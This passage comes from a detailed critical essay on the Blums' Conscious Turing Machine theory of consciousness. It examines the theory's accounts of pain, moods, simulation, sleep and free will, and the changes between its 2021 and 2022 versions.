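Treating a rise in weight as pleasure is risky, because weights can rise when nothing has improved. Suppose a processor reports a pain with a weight of −100, and the learning rule then halves the strength of its reports. The weight rises to −50, which on a plain reading counts as pleasure, though the injury is as bad as before. If the processor stopped reporting the pain, the weight would rise to zero, which would count as an even greater pleasure. The Blums rely on feedback to keep weights accurate, but they also design the machine to raise weights, and they do not say which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

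The rule for moods works better. Processors raise the weights they would otherwise assign by a fixed fraction of their size when the mood is positive, and lower them by the same fraction when it is negative. If the fraction is a tenth and the sizes of the unadjusted weights add up to 1,000, a good mood adds 100 to the sum of the weights, so it lasts until the unadjusted sum falls below −100. A bad mood lasts until that sum rises above +100. In between, the machine stays in whatever mood it was already in. This persistence follows from the definition and resembles the way human moods outlast their causes.

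### Does a function explain a feeling?

Ordinary computers handle interrupts much as the second suggestion describes. Many times a second, they save their current work, deal with the interruption and return to the work, and hardly anyone thinks this hurts them. So the obvious complaint about the Blums' account is that it explains what pain does without explaining how it feels. Closer to Truth's *Blums' Conscious Turing Machine* summarises their position as the view that the hard problem reduces to showing that subjective experience is computational, but a critic would say that this reduction itself needs an argument.

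In reply, the Blums side more with Dennett than with Chalmers, and do not think the gap between function and experience is insurmountable. They also say that the CTM seems to embody illusionism, the view of Dennett and Keith Frankish that consciousness as we ordinarily think of it is a kind of illusion. They explain that this does not deny the feeling. A film consists of still pictures, but the viewer's sense of continuous movement is real.

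Illusionism would help the Blums a lot. If all that needs explaining is why a system represents itself as having experiences, then the Model-of-the-World processor is the right kind of explanation. But the film has a viewer who already has experiences, and the CTM has no such viewer. Illusionism is also hard to reconcile with the promise of a robot that truly experiences pain rather than simulating it. Dennett himself argued in "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978) that the everyday concept of pain is too incoherent for any machine to satisfy. The Blums cite that paper only to disagree with him about animals.

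*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports another answer from defenders of global workspace theory, who say that global availability is central to what we mean by conscious experience in practice. This may well be right about awareness, but it is less convincing about suffering, because a person with pain asymbolia does not suffer even though her pain is available to the rest of her mind.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and that agreement on how to use the word does not determine it. He also uses "consciousness" and "awareness" as synonyms. A reader who does the same could easily mistake the Blums' definition of conscious awareness for a demonstration of consciousness, which they never say it is.

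Some later writers state the claim more strongly than the Blums, whose 2021 paper offers suggestions and a belief. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists the CTM's account of pain and pleasure as a sufficient condition. According to *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025), a complete and properly implemented CTM "is sure to generate consciousness".

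The computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira was one of the four named reviewers of *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, published in PNAS in 2022, and wrote the commentary that accompanied it, *A blueprint for conscious machines*. The Blums quote him as saying that the model addresses the hard problem directly and explains why systems subject to the laws of physics can have subjective experiences. Because he had reviewed the paper, his praise is well informed, but it doesn't come from a new reader. The Blums reject the word "blueprint" and call the CTM a framework for understanding consciousness, "not a blueprint for designing a conscious AI".

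### Adding a processor

The Blums readily explain any new phenomenon with another LTM processor, which is a particular problem for their argument that the machine can feel. That argument depends on the Model-of-the-World and Inner Speech processors, but the formal definition's seven components include neither. A machine could therefore satisfy the whole definition and be consciously aware on every tick without having anything the argument depends on.

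The machine could also be tiny. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Larissa Albantakis treats the CTM as a toy model of global workspace theory, and notes that on one reading of that theory, two neurons attached to a small recurrent workspace would qualify as conscious. The CTM's definition is hardly stricter. It requires about as many processors as ticks, so a machine with four processors and a lifetime of four ticks meets it. Such a machine submits its first real chunks at tick 1 and becomes consciously aware of the winning chunk at tick 4, when its lifetime ends.

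The Blums would presumably answer that this machine is aware only in the technical sense. In the question-and-answer section of *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, they say their explanation of the feeling applies to a CTM with a Model-of-the-World processor, and that they don't see how to do without one. They answer the complaint that naming such a processor over-specifies the model by saying that theirs is only an example, like Turing's universal machine, and that the idea matters more than the particular design. But Turing wrote out the instructions for his universal machine, so readers could check that the idea worked, while the Blums list the Model-of-the-World processor's jobs without giving an algorithm for any of them.

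### Simulating the machine

A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, so it can simulate every step of a CTM by working through the processors one at a time. The Blums say this simulation would not feel, even though it seems that it should if the CTM does. In their view, conscious awareness requires all the processors to receive the broadcast simultaneously, and the simulation would record that event without experiencing it.

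This answer is consistent with their view that inner workings matter and behaviour does not, but it means they disagree with many of their natural allies. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes the functionalist view that a Turing machine could experience pain and pleasure if it had the right tape and transition function. The Blums think the simulation would say "ouch" whenever the CTM did, only later, and would feel nothing. That makes it a philosophical zombie, an unconscious system that perfectly imitates a conscious one. Integrated information theory also permits zombies. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* explains that many people count this against the theory because it is hard to see what could scientifically justify a difference in experience with no difference in outward function.

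It is also unclear what simultaneity means here. The simulation preserves it in the CTM's own time, because every processor receives the chunk at tick t + h + 1 and none moves on until all have received it. The Blums must therefore mean simultaneity in physical time. But no physical machine or brain delivers a signal to ten million places at exactly the same instant, so they would need to say how much delay is compatible with feeling. A computer with fewer cores than the CTM has LTM processors would have to run at least some of the processors in turn, so by the Blums' reasoning a CTM programmed on it might feel nothing even if the program were perfect.

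## What changed between the 2021 and 2022 papers

The Blums' answer about simulation comes from a late revision of their second preprint, and by then they had altered the machine. Blum and Blum (2021) first described the altered machine in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective 2* on 29 July 2021, four months after the first paper appeared in its journal. PNAS put the article online on 20 May 2022, in an issue dated 24 May. The Blums kept revising the preprint until version 10, dated 5 July 2022. A citation of "the 2022 CTM" may therefore refer to either the PNAS article or version 10, which define free will differently. Version 1 of the preprint has the same title as both, but the clock of the machine it describes runs ten times as fast.

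The 2022 machine still has seven components and a six-part chunk, and the Blums still define conscious awareness as all the LTM processors receiving the broadcast. They also kept the theorem, along with the mistaken remark that where the processors are seated doesn't affect the sequence of broadcasts. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, the PNAS version, refers readers to the 2021 paper for the proof.

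The differences are easiest to see side by side. The entries for the 2021 paper follow its revised preprint.

| | 2021 paper | Second preprint, version 1 (July 2021) | 2022 paper (PNAS) | Second preprint, version 10 (July 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | About the number of ticks in the lifetime | Large, unspecified | More than 10⁷ | 10⁷ or more |
| Length of a tick | Not given | 10 milliseconds, as an example | About 100 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
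| Delay before awareness | h + 1 ticks | About 240 milliseconds | No figure in the main text | About 2.4 seconds |
| Length of a gist | About two lines of English | About one line, or 2¹⁰ bits | No figure in the main text | About 2¹⁰ bits |
| Learning rule | Multiply by 3/2 or 1/2 | Embolden or hush | Embolden or hush | Roughly, double or halve |
| Interrupt constant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Free will | Left to the second preprint | Freedom to compute and choose | Freedom to compute and choose | Power to break the laws of physics |
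| Claim about the whole machine | It is conscious | It is conscious and feels that it is | It feels conscious | It feels conscious |

### A longer life and a slower clock

In the 2021 paper, the machine needed roughly as many processors as the number of ticks it would run for. At ten ticks a second, a machine with ten million processors would run for less than twelve days.

In the 2022 paper, the number of processors and the machine's lifetime are independent. The machine has more than ten million processors and a lifetime of about 10¹⁰ ticks, or about 32 years at ten ticks a second, a rate the Blums take from the brain's alpha rhythm. With ten million processors, the average one now reaches STM about a thousand times in its life instead of once. That is still only about once every twelve days, which gives little support to the claim that background thoughts are constantly in consciousness.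 But the new minimum number of processors excludes the four-processor machine that satisfied the 2021 definition.

The 2022 paper also replaces each processor's unbounded memory with room for a small multiple of T chunks. A processor needs that much because on every tick it stores the chunk it submitted and the chunk it received. If each gist takes 2¹⁰ bits, the gists alone fill about 2.5 terabytes per processor over a lifetime, or about 25 million terabytes for the whole machine. The Blums let processors prune their records periodically, keeping mainly what was terrible, wonderful or unexpected.

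The change in clock speed matters most for how the theory relates to evidence. In version 1 of the preprint, a chunk takes about 230 milliseconds to climb the tree and another 10 to reach the processors. The Blums remark that people seem to take about this long to become aware of some decisions they have made unconsciously. In version 10, the ticks are ten times as long and the delay is about 2.4 seconds, yet the Blums call it consistent with Benjamin Libet's experiments on the same subject. Because they report agreement for both figures, that agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

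The 2022 paper has a similar problem, although its main text gives no figure for the delay. The Blums compare the climb up the tree to the first phase of conscious access in the brain, which Dehaene and his colleagues put at roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. With version 1's clock, the climb falls within that range. With the 2022 numbers, the tree has at least 24 levels and the climb takes at least 2.4 seconds, eight times the upper limit.

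The slow climb also delays exchanges between processors. If a processor answers a broadcast at once, the others receive its answer at least 25 ticks later, after 24 other chunks have been broadcast. In the latest revision of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum suggest a tree with eight children at each node instead of two, which would cut the climb to 0.8 seconds. They say this "better mirrors what goes on in a brain".

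### Changes to the rules

In 2021, the Blums first defined a deterministic machine, in which the higher score always wins, as a step toward the probabilistic one. In the second paper they go straight to coin-flip neurons, and they usually use "deterministic" for a machine whose coin flips come from a pseudo-random number generator, so that weak chunks can still win. The 2021 sense also appears in version 10, because the question-and-answer section at the end still compares the probabilistic machine with the old deterministic one. One answer there mistakenly says that the larger score decides each contest in the probabilistic machine.

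The new learning rule is based on a chunk's value rather than its correctness. A processor gives its chunks more weight after one loses to a less valuable chunk, and less weight after one wins over a more valuable chunk. This suits questions and pains better than the 2021 rule did, since they can be valuable without being true. Version 10 also suggests multiplying the weight by 2 for an increase and 1/2 for a decrease, so that one of each cancels exactly, whereas factors of 3/2 and 1/2 left the processor with less weight than before.

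The new rule has its own bias, however. Each competition has one winner, so the rule can lower at most one processor's intensities, but it can raise those of any number of losers. If 500 losing chunks were better than the winner, 500 processors' intensities go up and one processor's go down. When all processors' intensities grow at the same rate, their shares of STM stay the same, but the total intensity rises, and so does the machine's enthusiasm as the Blums define it.

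The interrupt constant, which made every processor drop its work when the total intensity was high enough, appears in neither the 2022 paper's main text nor the second preprint. The Blums don't say they removed it, and they refer readers to the 2021 paper for further details of the machine, so anyone programming the 2022 version has to decide whether to include it.

### From awareness to attention

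In the 2021 paper, links mattered because they let processors do work unconsciously. The 2022 paper adds that links also help keep things in consciousness. After a broadcast, linked processors may send one another chunks about it, and the Blums say this traffic reinforces the machine's conscious awareness. They relate it to what Dehaene and Changeux call ignition, in which activity spreading through the brain passes a threshold and starts to sustain itself.

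The comparison with ignition is loose, and the Blums have changed which part of the machine they apply it to. In version 1 they matched ignition to the competition and the broadcast, and added that actual ignition is "significantly more subtle and complicated". By version 10 they count messages sent over links about a broadcast as part of conscious processing, although they define communication over links as unconscious. The CTM has no threshold for broadcasts, and it replaces the chunk in STM on every tick regardless of how the processors respond. A newborn machine has no links, so it could not have ignition in the 2022 sense, but it would still be consciously aware by definition.

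The Blums also explain to neuroscientists that "conscious awareness" in their theory is roughly what neuroscientists call attention, and that the "feeling of consciousness" is roughly what neuroscientists call awareness. This clears up much confusion, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If researchers found evidence of awareness without a wide broadcast, the Blums could now reply that they had only defined attention.

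The Blums' claim about the whole machine also became more cautious. Version 1 still has the sentence about seeing from outside that something about the CTM is conscious. In the 2022 paper, the Blums instead ask why the CTM considers itself conscious, and propose that it "feels conscious". In version 10, they say explicitly that they are arguing that it feels conscious, "not that it is conscious". The change is smaller than it sounds, because a machine that really feels anything is already conscious in the sense that interests most philosophers.

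The wording about pain changed slightly. In 2021 Blum and Blum gave "the pain of a torn ligament" as an example of a gist. In version 1 the example is a description of that pain, and in the 2022 paper it is "a (description of) pain". The new wording treats the gist as a code for pain, but the 2022 paper still lists unpleasant sensations themselves among the words of Brainish, so it remains unclear whether a gist is the pain itself or a code for it.

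The second paper also has a test for what belongs to the self. If the same thought repeatedly reaches STM and is followed by the same movement of an actuator, the Model-of-the-World processor treats that actuator as part of the machine. This is a sensible way for a robot to identify its arms, but it would also count a reliable voice-controlled lamp as part of the robot, if the lamp qualifies as an actuator. The test would be of little use for well-practised skills, because by then the commands travel over links and no thought reaches STM before the movement.

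### Blindness, sleep and meditation

The longest argument in the 2021 paper is about pain and pleasure, while the 2022 paper gives a series of shorter explanations instead. Blindsight, which was in a footnote in 2021, is now in the main text. The explanation is still that visual information travels over links and bypasses STM. The Blums suggest that the fault is either a break in the Up-Tree or some inability to compete. A break ten levels up could cut off 1,024 processors, so it would affect sight alone only if the vision processors were all grouped together. If the vision processors competed badly, they would still win occasionally because the machine is probabilistic, and the patient would have occasional glimpses.

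The Blums cite a study by Ajina and Bridge of people with damage to the primary visual cortex. Only those with blindsight still had a working connection between the brain area that detects motion and a relay for signals from the eye, which supports the idea of a bypass. The Blums think the information then probably reaches the motor cortex, but this is their inference.

In the Blums' account, a link forms only after conscious exchanges, so a machine whose vision processors had never reached STM would have no link from them to the walking processor and could not have blindsight. If people worked the same way, someone whose visual cortex had never functioned would be blind and would not have blindsight.

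Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. In one experiment, people watch a film and count the passes made by players in white shirts, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In the CTM, the counting task reaches all the processors, and the vision processor gives high intensities to white things and very low ones to black things, such as the gorilla. Coin flips decide the competitions to reach STM. If the gorilla stays in view for five seconds, it enters 50 competitions, and with a 1.4% chance of winning each, it has about an even chance of never reaching STM. Identical machines could differ in whether they saw it, as viewers do.

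The Blums explain change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene, by the shortness of gists. Their example is a murder-mystery film in which the furniture, the flowers and even the corpse's clothes change between shots. One gist, listing the room, the main characters and the body on the floor, describes both the first scene and the last. The Blums' English version of it is 106 characters long, or 848 bits at eight bits per character, so it just fits into 2¹⁰ bits. The camera also cuts away during each change, so the vision processor never receives a signal that anything has moved.

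Sleep requires a new processor. When the machine needs rest, this Sleep processor raises the intensity of its own chunks until they keep almost everything else out of STM. It also blocks most input and movement. These chunks have an empty gist, so the Blums consider the machine "not conscious or barely so", although under their formal definition it is consciously aware of the empty chunk. As the need for sleep falls, other chunks reach STM and a Dream Creator starts to submit ideas from the day's concerns. The other processors respond, and the exchange of broadcasts is the dream. The machine can fly in a dream because the parts of its world model that check for consistency get no input from the environment.

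Suppose ten million other processors each submit a chunk of intensity 1. To hold them to about one intrusion in an eight-hour night, the Sleep processor would need an intensity of nearly three trillion. By the Blums' definitions, the machine would be far more enthusiastic asleep than awake. Since intensity starts as the size of the weight, it would also be either ecstatic or miserable. If it still had the 2021 interrupt constant, falling asleep would set off the alarm unless the constant were above three trillion, a level hardly any injury could reach. The Blums say that raising the Sleep processor's intensity has roughly the same effect as lowering every other processor's. That is true for access to STM, but only lowering the others' intensities would avoid these problems.

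Version 1 also has a section on altered states of consciousness, which the Blums moved to an online appendix for PNAS. In it, a Mindful Meditation processor learns through practice to fill STM with its own chunks. Its broadcasts lead the other processors to quieten themselves and attend less to their links. The Model-of-the-World processor can then no longer transmit to them what is self and what is not, so the boundary dissolves. The Blums point to brain-imaging studies in which psilocybin reduced connectivity between regions. But their new learning rule quietens a processor only if its chunk has reached STM, and during successful meditation hardly any chunks do except the meditation processor's. The 2021 rule, which could also weaken processors whose chunks fail to reach STM, would have fit this account better.

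### Free will

In the 2022 paper the Blums define free will as the freedom to work out the consequences of different actions, as far as time, memory and information allow, and to choose the one that best suits one's goals. Their example is a CTM playing chess. A processor broadcasts that there is a choice of moves worth thinking about. Other processors suggest moves or raise objections, and the winning suggestions and objections pass through STM in turn. The Blums say that until the machine has done this work, it does not know what it will choose and is free to choose whatever it finds best.

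Afterwards the machine can report the part of the discussion that passed through STM, but not the traffic over links. A move may therefore seem to come out of nowhere, although the machine knows that it came from inside itself. The Blums attribute the feeling of free will to knowing that there are choices while not knowing everything about how one makes them.

This is an attractive account of the feeling of free will, but the definition of free will is too broad. An ordinary chess program computes consequences within a time limit and picks the move that best serves its goal, so it would have free will too. In version 10, the Blums instead reserve the term for a power to decide in ways that physical law forbids, which means that nobody has free will. They explain the feeling as the conscious knowledge that one can compute before deciding and will decide better as a result. A chess program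 lacks this knowledge because it broadcasts nothing to an audience of processors. The Blums had promised in the 2022 paper to argue that the CTM has free will, but six weeks later they answer "We don't" to the question of how they argue for it.

The new definition is clearer, but it treats a feeling as a kind of knowledge. The Blums were unwilling to define the feeling of consciousness, and they don't explain why this feeling should be so much easier to define.

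The argument doesn't depend on chance. A machine of ten million processors makes about ten million coin flips per tick, and the Blums propose replacing them with the output of a pseudo-random generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no other fast program can distinguish from real coin flips. Once the seed is fixed, everything the machine does follows from its starting state and its inputs. Its processors can't detect the difference, so the machine would feel as free as before.

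Nobody has proved that generators of this quality exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. But the Blums don't need generators this strong. The chess story would apply unchanged even to the deterministic machine of 2021, because that machine would still face choices it had not yet worked out and would be unable to report what passed over its links.

Libet's experiments seem to threaten free will because the brain appears to decide before the person knows. The Blums don't think the results settle the question, and they cite work suggesting that random fluctuations in brain activity may account for the delay. The latest revision of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* gives a better reply. Blum and Blum point out that each processor's proposal climbs the tree alongside rival proposals. The machine therefore hasn't fully made the decision when the winning processor submits its proposal,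 and it becomes aware of the outcome soon after the competition ends.

### Later versions

In 2023 the Blums wrote about the CTM and artificial general intelligence in the journal *Engineering*. The bigger changes came in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, first posted in 2024. Its latest revision calls the reception of a broadcast by all processors "conscious attention" and uses "conscious awareness" for subjective experience, which the 2021 and 2022 papers call the feeling of consciousness. Saying that "the CTM is consciously aware of the chunk" is therefore a much stronger claim in the later work. Weight is now called "value", and intensity and mood are now auxiliary information at the end of the chunk.

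Several revisions address gaps in the 2021 machine. A gist is now a sequence of at most eight Brainish words, each consisting of a processor's number and a time. All the LTM processors share the work of the Model-of-the-World processor, so that work is no longer optional. Something like the interrupt also returns in a better form. Each processor has its own threshold, which it compares with the value of the winning chunk rather than with the total intensity. Only a negative value obliges the processor to drop other work and seek relief, so high intensity with a positive value would no longer trigger an interrupt.

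In 2021 the Blums gave informal reasons for believing that the machine would feel something. In 2022 they adopt two axioms about feeling. The first is that the simultaneous reception of a broadcast evokes a unitary experience. The second is that when all the processors also "unpack" the chunk, this evokes a particular subjective experience. This approach is more candid because it makes the assumption explicit, but a reader who doubted the conclusion in 2021 can now doubt the axioms.

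The Blums also call the machine "clearly buildable", though in July 2022 they had no implementation of it. Villecroze was working on one, and Paul Liang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, was using machine learning to develop a version of Brainish. The Blums distinguish Liang's version from the formal Brainish in their latest revision.
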